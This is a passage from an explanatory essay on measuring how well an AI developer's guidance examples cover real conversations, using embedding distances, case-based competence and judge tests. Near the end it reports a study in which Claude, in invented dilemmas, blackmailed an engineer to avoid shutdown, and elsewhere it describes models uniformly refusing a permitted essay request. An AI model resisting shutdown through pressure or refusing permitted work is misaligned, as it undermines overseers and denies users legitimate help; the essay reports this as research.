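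The material about birds scored far lower than the material about the fund, so the method did find neglected material. But the score for birds was still 43.2% rather than zero, even though none of the five questions was about birds. Embeddings of two texts on unrelated subjects are rarely at a distance of 1 or more, because the texts usually have something in common, even if only that both are factual English prose.

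This makes the overall score of 66.5% look better than it should. The cluster scores imply that about 26 of the 55 passages were about birds, so the questions ignore almost half the material. Broestl and colleagues say that the score is only useful for comparing one set of questions with another, and that a score of 100% would be undesirable because the questions would then match the text of the documents exactly.

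A developer can find the bottom of its own scale by measuring the distance from its traffic to clearly unrelated texts, such as passages from a tractor repair manual. If those texts score 40%, a score of 40% means no coverage.

#### The weighted formula

Broestl and colleagues also define a weighted version of the measure, meant to put more emphasis on clusters with more content. It works out the coverage of each cluster separately and multiplies it by the cluster's share of the passages. With n passages in total and |Cₖ| of them in cluster k, the printed formula is

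C_weighted = Σₖ (|Cₖ| / n) × (1 − (1/|Cₖ|) Σ_{i in Cₖ} dᵢ)

Multiplying out the brackets gives

C_weighted = Σₖ |Cₖ| / n − (1/n) Σₖ Σ_{i in Cₖ} dᵢ

The cluster sizes add up to n, so the first term is 1. Every passage belongs to exactly one cluster, so the double sum is just the sum over all passages. The result is

C_weighted = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ

which is the unweighted formula again. The two can never differ, whatever clusters the analyst uses. With the five distances from earlier, suppose the three smallest form one cluster and the other two form another. The clusters' coverage is 85% and 47.5%, and the weighted result is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 70%, the same as before.

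The unweighted formula already gives large clusters more influence because they contain more passages. To get a different figure, an analyst could weight every cluster equally, which here produces 66.25%. Equal weighting would suit a developer that doesn't want a few very common requests to dominate the result.

A third formula, which does change the result, counts a question as covering a cluster only if the question is within a cutoff distance of the cluster's centre. A cluster with no such question contributes zero. If none of the five questions were close enough to the bird cluster, the overall score in that trial would fall from 66.5% to about 46%. The drawback is again having to choose a cutoff. Broestl and colleagues found useful values anywhere from 0.15 to 0.8, depending on the technical details and the use.

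#### Removing outliers

Before calculating coverage, Broestl and colleagues use an algorithm called Local Outlier Factor to remove questions that appear irrelevant. It looks for points that are in much sparser areas than their neighbours. They acknowledge that the algorithm doesn't show why a question is unusual.

This step is risky for guidance examples. An example about a user in crisis may be far from the rest of the set because it is the only one on its subject, and the algorithm might remove it. Keeping it does little harm, since an example far from all the traffic is the nearest example to few conversations.

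### Why a small example set scores so low

Nearest-neighbour coverage can be low for reasons unrelated to the quality of the examples. With 40 examples, 10,000 conversations and k = 5, it is about 2%, even if the examples are a random sample of the traffic.

If an example is drawn at random from the same traffic and ranked with the other 9,999 conversations by distance from a chosen conversation, it is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places. It lies inside the ball around that conversation if it takes one of the first five places, which has a probability of 5/10,000, or 0.05%. With 40 examples, the average number inside the ball is 40 × 0.0005 = 0.02. The chance that a ball contains at least one example is just under 2%, because two examples occasionally fall in the same ball.

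Naeem and colleagues give an exact formula for the expected coverage when both sets come from the same distribution. With N conversations and M examples, it is

E = 1 − [(N − 1)(N − 2)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)(M + N − 2)…(M + N − k)]

The fraction is the probability that the k points nearest to a conversation are all conversations. Of the 10,039 other points, 9,999 are conversations, so the nearest point is a conversation with probability 9,999/10,039. If it is, the second nearest is also a conversation with probability 9,998/10,038, and so on. Multiplying the five fractions gives 0.9802, so expected coverage is 1 − 0.9802, or 1.98%, which agrees with the rough calculation.

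The formula doesn't depend on the subject of the texts or on how many dimensions the embeddings have. Naeem and colleagues checked it against random points in 64 dimensions and photographs of faces in 4,096 dimensions, and the results matched it.

The 2% isn't a strict maximum. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, point out that a single point can fall inside many balls at once, and in more of them as the number of dimensions grows. Placing 40 examples at such points could do better than a random draw, but no one writing guidance examples aims for that. A reader who expects a scale from 0 to 100% would take 2% as proof that the examples are nearly useless.

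#### Larger balls or a smaller sample

Naeem and colleagues recommend choosing k and the sizes of both sets so that the expected coverage between two samples from the same distribution is above 95%. They used 10,000 images in each set with k = 5, which gives 96.9%. A developer isn't going to write 10,000 guidance examples, so they have to change k or the number of conversations. The table shows the expected coverage for 40 examples drawn at random from the traffic.

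| Conversations | k | Average share of traffic in a ball | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 720 | 7.2% | 95% |
| 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 97% |

For a given number of examples, the result depends almost entirely on the share of traffic in each ball. If a developer increases its sample from 10,000 to 100,000 conversations without changing k, coverage will fall to a tenth of what it was, even though the examples and the traffic are the same.

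Larger balls raise the score but make the measure coarser. At k = 720, the average ball holds 7.2% of the traffic, which is more than the combined share of health questions and personal distress in the developer's original sample. With balls that large, an example about a headache could count as covering a conversation about divorce.

Shrinking the sample to 40 conversations also makes the result noisy. Harmful requests made up 0.5% of the original sample, and 82% of random samples of 40 would contain none. The developer could average the result over many samples, but the balls would still be too large.

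#### Correcting for the expected score

The developer can keep the small balls and compare the examples' coverage with that of the same number of randomly drawn conversations. If the 40 examples cover 1% of conversations at k = 5, that is about half of the 1.98% that 40 randomly drawn conversations would cover.

Salvy and colleagues build such a correction into the measure itself. Their version counts how many generated images lie in each ball, up to a maximum of k. They calculate the expected total for two samples of any sizes from the same distribution, and for samples in which a growing share of the generated images is far from the real ones. They use these values to convert the raw score to a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the generated set does as well as one in which half the images are real and the rest are far from any real image.

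For 40 guidance examples, a score of 0.5 would mean that the set covers the traffic about as well as 20 randomly drawn conversations, which is much easier to interpret than 1%. But most of Salvy and colleagues' tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 25,000 images in each set. The formula allows for sets of very different sizes, but those tests don't show how noisy the score would be with 40 examples and 10,000 conversations.

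### Calibration with held-out conversations

The corrections above apply only to nearest-neighbour balls. A more general method is to take a random sample of as many conversations as there are guidance examples, and measure how well it covers the rest of the traffic under the same rule. This also works for a fixed cutoff and doesn't require a formula.

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) use this method to study how much of the variety in human writing language models reproduce. They compare models with people on three tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, listing ten unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. For each task, they randomly split the human texts into two halves, using one as the reference set and holding out the other for comparison.

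They then set a cutoff from the reference set. They find each text's distance to its 15th-nearest neighbour and take the median of these distances. A reference text counts as covered if at least one model output lies within the cutoff. The held-out human texts go through the same procedure, and the result is a ratio:

R = coverage by the model's texts / coverage by the held-out human texts

The average results over 50 random splits and ten model configurations were:

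| Task | Held-out human texts | Model texts | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 88.9% | 35.2% | 0.40 |
| Unrelated words | 89.4% | 38.6% | 0.43 |
| Fan fiction | 88.5% | 46.7% | 0.53 |

Texts written by people cover only about 89% of the reference set, so a model's coverage should be judged against that figure rather than 100%.

Coverage comparisons need the same number of texts from each source. When Yang and colleagues used 200 held-out fan-fiction passages instead of 2,000, human coverage fell from 88.5% to 65.7%, and the best model's coverage fell from 55.3% to 35.1%. Comparing 200 model texts with 2,000 human texts would have made the model look much worse than it was.

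The ratio still depends on the cutoff and the embedding model. For fan fiction, R was 0.36 with a strict cutoff and 0.70 with a loose one, and it rose from 0.53 to 0.59 with a different embedding model. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain. But the finding that the models covered less than the held-out human texts is fairly secure, because it held for every cutoff and embedding model that Yang and colleagues tried.

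#### Applying it to guidance examples

The invented developer could draw 40 conversations at random from a set outside its 10,000 and treat them as guidance examples. If they came from the 10,000, each would be at distance 0 from itself. Suppose these 40 conversations cover 20% of the traffic at a cutoff of 0.3, and the 40 guidance examples cover 12%. Then R is 12/20, or 0.6. The developer should repeat the draw perhaps 50 times and report the range, since one set of 40 may miss a large area of use.

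If the conversations and examples differ in form, R partly measures that difference. Yang and colleagues had this problem with fan fiction because the models wrote complete short stories, while the human texts were excerpts written for a fan community. Tidy guidance examples and messy logs also differ in form, which is another reason to have the same model summarise both in the same format.

R = 1 isn't a target either, because a set that concentrates on hard cases will probably score lower. A set carefully spread across the traffic could score above 1, because a random draw fills some of its 40 places with near-duplicates.

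The ratio can also vary a lot within the traffic. Yang and colleagues ranked the reference texts from typical to unusual and calculated R separately for the most unusual 30%. For the best model on fan fiction, R was 0.62 overall but only 0.41 for these texts. A developer could do the same with its conversations, and would probably find that coverage is worse for unusual situations than overall.

### Distances between whole distributions

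All the measures so far begin with individual conversations. Some statistical distances instead compare two whole sets of points, and people often use them to check whether generated data resembles real data.

#### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is based on average similarities. The analyst picks a similarity function s that equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A common choice is s(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Then

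MMD² = average s within the traffic + average s within the examples − 2 × average s between the two

If the two sets have the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 within the traffic, 0.50 within the examples and 0.25 between them. Then MMD² is 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. The examples resemble one another more than they resemble the traffic, as one would expect if many of them are about distress and harm.

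#### Sliced Wasserstein distance

If each set is pictured as a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. With 40 examples and 10,000 conversations, each example has to supply the earth for 250 conversations.

Finding the pairing of conversations and examples with the smallest average squared distance is slow for large sets of embeddings, but it is easy when every point is a single number. The analyst sorts both sets and pairs the points in order, starting with the smallest in each. Suppose four conversations are at 1, 2, 3 and 10, and four examples are at 1, 2, 3 and 4. The pairs differ by 0, 0, 0 and 6. The distance between the sets is the square root of the average squared difference, which is 3.

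The sliced version uses this shortcut on embeddings. It picks a random direction, reduces each embedding to a single number for how far it extends in that direction, and compares the sorted numbers. It repeats this for many directions and averages the squared results. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) uses an extended form of it to compare generated text with real text.

#### Why they don't show where the gap is

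If the four examples are instead at 4, 5, 6 and 13, every matched pair differs by 3, so the distance is again 3. In the earlier set, three conversations had a perfect match and one had nothing near it, whereas here every example is moderately far from its matched conversation. The developer would need to fix these two sets in quite different ways, even though the distance is the same.

Fox and colleagues found a similar problem with the Fréchet distance, which is widely used to compare whole distributions of images. It couldn't distinguish a generator that left out entire classes of images from one that produced unrealistic images. Nearest-neighbour measures are sums over individual points, so an analyst can see which points contribute most.

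The full Wasserstein calculation can recover some of this information, because it produces a matching that shows which conversations are furthest from the examples assigned to them. The sliced version loses this because it makes a different matching for every direction. It is simpler, though, to list the conversations that are furthest from their nearest example and read them.

Like total variation distance, whole-distribution distances penalise any difference in proportions, even a deliberate one. They are better suited to comparing two samples of traffic, such as those from consecutive months, where the developer wants to detect a change in proportions.

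Some scores of this type are also unstable. MAUVE, a popular score for generated text, groups texts with k-means and compares what share of each set falls in each cluster. Kornhardt and colleagues found that its value depended on the number of texts and clusters, and that under the standard setting it still hadn't settled after 5,000 texts.

### What embeddings miss

Every measure in this section assumes that texts with similar embeddings describe similar situations. The assumption holds reasonably well for subject matter, but much less well for the small details that often decide which response is right.

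#### Negation

The summaries "The user has lost a parent and wants the airline to waive a fee" and "The user has not lost a parent and wants the airline to waive a fee" differ by one word, and many embedding models would place them very close together. But an assistant can honestly mention a bereavement only in the first case.

An embedding model can place two statements with opposite meanings closer together than two that say nearly the same thing. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity, which is one minus cosine distance, is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

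Other tests have found the same weakness in several models. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a sentence with one that should be close to it and one that should be further away, and most models ranked the two in the wrong order. The small model bge-small gave the sentence that should be closer a similarity of 0.89 and the other 0.95. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the researchers wanted to use embeddings to check a model's answers against a reference answer, but the negated reference answer was nearly as close to the reference as the model's own conclusion was.

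The weakness varies with the type of change and the embedding model. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested embedding models on sentences with small, controlled changes. Negating a sentence or replacing a word with its opposite often caused errors, while replacing a word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal", accounted for only about 9% of them. Many models still handled negation moderately well, so a developer may be able to avoid part of the problem by choosing its model carefully.

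Further training may help too. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) used sentences written by a language model to retrain embedding models to detect negation and hedging (saying that something might be true rather than that it is). One of the models was a version of MPNet, the family that Clio's embeddings come from.

There is also some evidence that embeddings contain information about negation that the distance calculation fails to use. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in models that embed both text and images, adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding in a fairly consistent direction across concepts, but the similarity score didn't make proper use of this. If the same holds for text-only models, a developer could train a small classifier to detect negation from the embeddings they already have.

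#### Details in long texts

A single embedding represents a whole text, so each detail affects it less as the text gets longer. Some models average the vectors of the words and word pieces. If one of 20 equally long passages changes, the average for the whole text moves only a twentieth as far as the average for that passage. Kornhardt and colleagues note that averaging can give two quite different texts the same embedding. Other models use only the vector at the end of the text, which may barely change when the beginning does.

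For instance, the café owner's request for a false statement would hardly affect an embedding of her whole conversation. It would affect an embedding of a short summary more, if the summary mentions it.

#### Checking what closeness means

Yang and colleagues tested how often texts that were close by their measure also seemed similar to readers. Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs without knowing which ones counted as covered. For uses of a rope, the judges found a clear match in 77% of covered pairs of human and model texts and 23% of uncovered ones. The judgments agreed much less with the distances for fan fiction, where 32% of covered pairs clearly shared a specific event, compared with 11% of uncovered pairs.

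Closeness was informative in both tasks, but most of the "covered" pairs of longer texts described different events. Guidance examples resemble the stories more than they resemble the rope uses, because the response often depends on what happened. The judges agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.49), so part of the mismatch comes from cases that people find unclear too.

A developer can test the measure more directly by writing a twin for each of its 40 examples, changing only the detail that determines the right response, and measuring the distance between each example and its twin. The shoplifter and the shop owner in OpenAI's examples are such a pair. Suppose 35 of the 40 twins fall within the cutoff of 0.3. At that cutoff, the measure can match conversations to examples by subject, but it usually can't distinguish cases that need different responses. Lowering the cutoff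 until it excludes most twins may also exclude nearly all real conversations.

Embeddings can still save a lot of work as a first filter. The developer could use them to find the five nearest examples for each conversation, then ask a language model or a person whether any of the five settles what the assistant should do. That takes at most 50,000 comparisons instead of 400,000, and the developer no longer has to rely on distance to decide whether an example applies. But the filter can miss an example that rests on the same consideration in a different setting, as when a pregnancy and a friend's sobriety both call for discretion. The developer should therefore also check some conversations against all 40 examples.

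## Whether a nearby example settles the case

One user asks an assistant, "My wife has forgotten her email password. How do I get into her account?" Another asks, "My wife has changed her email password. How do I get into her account?" The questions differ by only one word. The first user needs the steps for recovering an account, ideally with his wife beside him. The second is probably trying to get into an account his wife has deliberately locked him out of, and the assistant shouldn't help with that.

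A third user wants to hide beef stock in a soup so that his vegetarian mother-in-law won't notice. The same consideration decides this case and the changed password, though their topics are unrelated. In each, a woman has made a choice that is hers to make, and the user wants to get around it without her knowing.

Suppose that in one of the invented developer's guidance examples, a user wants to open a flatmate's locked diary, and the assistant declines and suggests talking to the flatmate. An embedding model would probably place this example about equally far from both password requests, and much further from the soup. Yet the example leads to the right answer for the changed password and the soup, and to the wrong one for the forgotten password. To avoid counting the forgotten password as covered or the soup as uncovered, the developer needs a covering relation that depends on the decision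 shown in the example.

### Coverage sets and competence

Case-based reasoning offers such a relation. A stored case *solves* a new problem if adapting the case's old solution gives a correct answer. In a program that values houses, the sale of a three-bedroom house might solve the valuation of the four-bedroom house next door but not the valuation of a farm.

In 1995, Smyth and Keane, in *Remembering To Forget*, built two definitions on this relation:

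- The **coverage set** of a case is the set of problems that the case can solve.
- The **reachability set** of a problem is the set of cases that can solve it.

Leake and Wilson (2011), in *How Many Cases Do You Need?*, write competence as a share:

Competence = problems solved correctly / all problems

If the cases are guidance examples and the problems are conversations, competence is traffic coverage, where an example covers a conversation if it solves it. Suppose the developer has three examples and five conversations. The first example is the locked diary, the second is about helping a relative who has lost a login, and the third is about a user who wants to serve a guest food that the guest avoids.

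| Conversation | Examples that settle it |
|---|---|
| Get into a wife's account after she forgot the password | Lost login |
| Get into a wife's account after she changed the password | Locked diary |
| Hide beef stock from a vegetarian | Locked diary, guest's food |
| Switch off a husband's alarm so that he misses a job interview | Locked diary |
| Shorten a thank-you note | None |

The right-hand column lists each conversation's reachability set. The coverage set of the locked diary contains three conversations, and competence is 4/5, or 80%.

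The developer can also work out what each example contributes. Deleting the guest's food example would leave competence at 80%, because the locked diary example also settles the soup. Smyth and Keane call such a case auxiliary. Deleting the lost login example would leave nothing to settle the forgotten password. They call a case pivotal when no other case can settle what it settles.

Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, divide the credit equally when several cases solve the same problem, so each of n cases gets 1/n. The locked diary example scores 1 + ½ + 1 = 2.5, the lost login example 1 and the guest's food example 0.5. The scores add up to 4, the number of conversations that the examples settle.

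These distinctions matter when someone shortens an example set. Smyth and Keane started a house-valuation program with 50 cases, which together solved all 160 test problems. The program learned new cases as it worked but could keep only 75. Competence fell to 86% when it deleted cases at random, and to 80% when it deleted the cases with the lowest estimated usefulness, based on how often they came up and how much time they saved. Competence stayed at 100% when it deleted auxiliary cases first and pivotal ones last. This was one small program, but it shows why a developer shouldn't drop a guidance example just because it rarely applies, since that example may be the only one that settles its cases.

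### Why examples can't stand in for traffic

Nobody can list all future problems, so Smyth and Keane assume that the stored cases are a fair sample of them. A program can then estimate its competence by checking which of its own cases solve which others. They warn that their method works less well if the assumption is false.

The assumption that stored examples are a representative sample is reasonable for a program that stores problems as they arrive, but false for guidance examples, because people choose them for being difficult. In the developer's original set, 29 of the 40 examples concerned health, distress or harm, subjects that made up 8% of conversations. Suppose the examples settle 90% of cases on those subjects and 20% of all others. If the developer treated its examples as a sample of traffic, it would estimate that they settle 71% of cases, but on real traffic they would settle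 26%.

The estimate can also be far too low. A common check is leave-one-out testing, in which each example is hidden in turn to see whether the others settle it. If the developer has carefully avoided duplicates, no example settles any other, so the check gives 0% even if the set settles a large share of real conversations.

Leake and Wilson compared several ways of estimating competence while a collection is still growing. They used four sets of data, in which a program had to classify internet images, physics particles, people's incomes and cars. At each size, they compared the estimates with the program's accuracy on problems it hadn't stored. The methods were:

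- leave-one-out testing on all stored cases, and on only 50 of them
- a formula based on groups of cases that overlap in what they solve
- a Monte Carlo method, which picks 50 random points in the space of possible problems and counts how many are similar enough to a stored case.

Leave-one-out and Monte Carlo both tracked accuracy closely for the images and particles. For incomes and cars, full leave-one-out tracked it best of these three and Monte Carlo worst. The overlap formula isn't meant to give a percentage, but its result kept rising almost linearly as cases were added, even after accuracy levelled off.

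Leake and Wilson also used the estimates to predict how many cases a program would need to get close to its best accuracy. After 120 cases, the Monte Carlo predictions were off by 2–18% of the final collection size, and the full leave-one-out predictions by 13–27%. Leave-one-out on 50 cases gave no prediction for two of the data sets and was off by 1,038% for another.

The good results for leave-one-out don't carry over to guidance examples, because Leake and Wilson drew their stored cases at random from the same data as their test problems, which made the stored cases representative. The Monte Carlo method doesn't need representative cases, but it does need a distribution to sample from, and a uniform sample of all possible conversations would be mostly nonsense. Leake and Wilson suggest sampling more often where future problems are likely, though they didn't test this. A developer with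 logs can easily do so by sampling real conversations.

Marquer, Badra and colleagues (2023), in *Less is Better*, likewise measure competence against a separate reference set. They define the worth of a case c in a collection B, judged on a reference set T, as the competence that would disappear with it:

worth(c) = competence(B, T) − competence(B without c, T)

In experiments, some cases lowered the competence of the whole collection, and a single case could help in one region of the problem space and cause harm in another. The locked diary example would cause such harm if it led the assistant to refuse the user whose wife forgot her password.

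We still need a way to decide whether a case solves a problem. In their experiments, Smyth and McKenna counted a problem as solved if it was similar enough to the retrieved case, and Leake and Wilson's Monte Carlo method used the same kind of shortcut. Both shortcuts are versions of the fixed cutoff from the previous section and have the same weakness.

### Testing with and without the example

A developer can test directly whether an example settles a conversation by checking what people or models decide with and without it:

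1. Draw a random sample of real conversations.
2. Give several judges the specification without any examples and ask what the assistant should do in each conversation. The judges can be people or models.
3. Give other judges, or fresh runs of the same models, the specification plus one example and ask again.
4. Record whether the usual answer changed and whether the judges agree more.
5. Have the people responsible for the specification decide the right answers separately, and check whether the judges moved towards them.

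To score agreement, the developer could use a formula from Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They measure how ambiguous a rule is by asking a varied group of raters whether it permits particular cases. If a share x of the raters say yes, disagreement on that case is

d = 4x(1 − x)

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. Dong and colleagues also ask whether the rule prohibits the case and combine the two answers, so a rater who can't tell what the rule implies also raises the score.

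Suppose ten judges decide whether the assistant should do what the user wants, first without the locked-diary example and then with it.

| Conversation | Yes without | Yes with | d without | d with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed password | 4 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Soup | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Forgotten password | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Thank-you note | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The example settles the changed-password conversation and largely settles the one about soup. But it also makes the judges less sure about the forgotten-password conversation, which they had all judged correctly. Average disagreement still falls from 0.49 to 0.33, so the developer should look at each conversation as well as the average.

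The developer should count easy conversations separately, as the thank-you note shows. No example settles it, but the judges agree on the right answer without one. The developer could therefore report three shares of traffic: conversations that the specification settles by itself, those that need an example and have one, and those that remain unsettled. Only the unsettled ones are gaps that a new example might fill.

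With 200 conversations, ten judges and the five nearest examples for each conversation, the test takes 12,000 judgments. If 30% of the sampled conversations are unsettled, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

Using a single judge would be a mistake. Dong and colleagues cite Clifford and colleagues' finding that different models applying the same principles agree only 73% of the time. If the developer used one judge before adding the example and another after, many answers would change for reasons unrelated to the example. Simulated raters also need checking against people. Dong and colleagues found a substantial correlation between simulated and human raters, but only tested it on university rules on speech. They also tried asking a model directly how ambiguous a rule was, which failed on rules that sounded clearer or vaguer than they were in practice. So a model's opinion that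 an example is clear isn't a good substitute for the test.

#### Copying the nearest answer

Judges can change their answers and agree more without having understood the example. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports the closest experiment to this test and shows how easily this happens. They gave models a refund or claims policy, a request and three past cases, and told them to decide by applying the policy. The requests were close calls, which one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had sometimes approved and sometimes denied.

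In one case, a customer asks the games shop Steam to refund a game they bought 9 days ago and played for 3 hours. An update has removed the online mode that the shop advertised. The policy guarantees refunds for under 2 hours of play and lets the reviewer decide other requests. The three past cases are nearly identical to this request, but each has a good reason for denial that this one lacks, such as 120 hours of play or a ban for cheating.

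DeepSeek approved the refund in one of six tries without past cases, and in none of six when given three past cases that ended in "deny". When Yao and colleagues changed only those three decisions to "approve", it approved the refund all six times. In one reply, it cited "similar past cases" as support.

Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7 across 65 requests under paraphrased versions of nine real policies. On invented policies, the increases were 53.7 points for DeepSeek and about 31 for both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

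The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues left out the decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial, possibly because a borderline request looks worse beside strong ones. The effect didn't bring the model closer to the right answer. Three people judged 40 of the requests, and the effect was about the same for requests they would approve (24.6 points) as for those they would deny (23.3).

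Switching the recorded decisions moved approval by 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request being decided, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. So the model relied on past decisions most when the cases looked almost the same, which is also when a small difference can do the most damage, as it could with the two password requests.

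Guidance examples may have less influence than these past cases did, because they often give reasons and the past cases gave only decisions. Yao and colleagues also chose requests on which DeepSeek wavered, so decisions on ordinary requests would probably change less. But the results are a good reason for the developer to repeat the test with an unrelated example of the same length, and again with the original example's answer reversed. If judges follow the reversed answer just as often, even where it contradicts the specification, they are probably copying it.

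### Disagreement as a sign of gaps

A developer can also run only the first half of the test and look for situations where models disagree. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) did this with over 300,000 scenarios and twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Models wrote the scenarios from random pairs of the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations. Each scenario is a request in which the two values conflict. These scenarios set one principle against another, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec Evals go through the Model Spec clause by clause. In one scenario, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

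For each scenario, a model described seven possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and matched each of the twelve responses to one of them. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most models.

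Three judge models then checked each response from five OpenAI models against the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec. A response was flagged if at least two judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell. Each row below comes from 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios | At least one model flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
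| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In another comparison, judges flagged all five models in 0.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as 5 to 13 times more violations where models disagree, but the figure refers only to scenarios in which all five models fail.

The increase in the middle column is unsurprising, since five different answers are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is more interesting because, if the Model Spec were clear, a wide range of answers should usually include at least one that complies. When none does, Zhang and colleagues suspect a flaw in the document. In some scenarios, they found that refusing would break the principle of assuming good intentions, while helping would break a safety principle. But difficult subjects could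 also raise both disagreement and the number of flags, even if the document had no flaw.

The judges' disagreement makes the exact figures uncertain. Each pair agreed on roughly 70% of responses, and overall agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.42). One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The judge o3 accepted a response that left them out, because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because of the omission. If one judge's flag is enough to fail a response, all five models fail in 49.4% of the most divided scenarios instead of 9.7%.

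Disagreement doesn't always call for a new example, either. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer ways to stay protected, and others only refused. The judges found all the responses compliant. If OpenAI prefers the more helpful ones, an example would be useful, but it may be content to allow both.

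#### When models agree on a wrong answer

A search for disagreement between models also misses scenarios where they all make the same mistake. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges flagged every refusal because, under the Model Spec, the assistant should present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion.

Zhang and colleagues consider the Model Spec's example about the tobacco company's business plan directly analogous. The analogy is open to question because the assistant can write that plan honestly, while this essay would have to defend a claim that the evidence contradicts. A developer could test whether the example settles the case by asking judges about the essay with and without the example. If the judges are still divided when they have the example, the developer has found a gap close to an existing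 example.

Shared mistakes may even outnumber the ones found through disagreement. Suppose the models disagree strongly on 500 of a developer's 10,000 conversations. At the rates above, all five models would fail in about 49 of those 500 and in about 67 of the other 9,500. The developer can use disagreement to decide where to look first, but should also check a random sample of conversations on which the models agree.

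These scenarios also can't be used to estimate traffic coverage. The values come from real conversations, but Zhang and colleagues paired them at random and looked for conflicts, so the shares don't show how often users make such requests.

The study offers more evidence against relying on distance. When removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues noticed that requests 0.4 apart in their embeddings usually shared a topic, but models could still respond to them differently. If the embeddings have length 1, this is a cosine distance of 0.08, well below the cutoff of 0.3 used earlier.

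### Coverage judged from model scores

Another way to compare tests without relying on their wording is to look at which models do well on them. If models that score well on one test always score well on another, the second test adds little. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, uses this idea to estimate how many different things a collection of benchmarks measures. For k benchmarks, the number is

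D = k² / Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ²

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between models' scores on benchmarks i and j. The sum includes each benchmark's correlation with itself, which is 1. Two unrelated benchmarks give D = 4/2 = 2, and two that rank models identically, with a correlation of 1, give 4/4 = 1. With a correlation of 0.8, D is 4/3.28, or about 1.2.

Wang found that 12 well-known benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics gave a D of 4.8 for the better half of the models on a public leaderboard. Seven of the twelve gave 90% coverage, meaning they accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on all twelve. Wang also split the benchmarks randomly into two groups of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the model that came top on one group didn't come top on the other. We would expect some of this disagreement because there were 148 models and the gaps between the top ones were small.

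The 90% figure measures only how well the seven tests represent the twelve. If none of the twelve covers how a model treats someone in distress, their scores can't reveal the omission. Using stored cases to represent future problems has the same limitation. The result also depends on which models are tested. Across all 295 models, D was only 2.1, because large differences in overall ability make most scores rise and fall together. Wang, an independent researcher, says the analysis supports no claims about deployment.

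The same calculation could still help a developer find redundant guidance examples. For each example, the with-and-without test measures how far it moves judges' answers on each conversation. If two examples move the same conversations in the same direction, their effects will correlate strongly, and the developer may be able to drop one. This could show that the examples about the locked diary and the guest's food are partial duplicates, though they share no topic.

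### How many examples are needed

People disagree about whether developers should write examples for many more situations or rely on models to generalise from a few. The best evidence for generalising comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). They wanted to stop Claude from doing serious harm in invented dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations and measured how often it still misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

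| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first training set closely matched the tests and showed the assistant behaving well in every conversation, but training on it helped little. Adding reasons helped far more. In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only had to give advice. Although these conversations looked quite different from the tests, they worked as well as 28 times as much closely matched data, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader set of safety tests.

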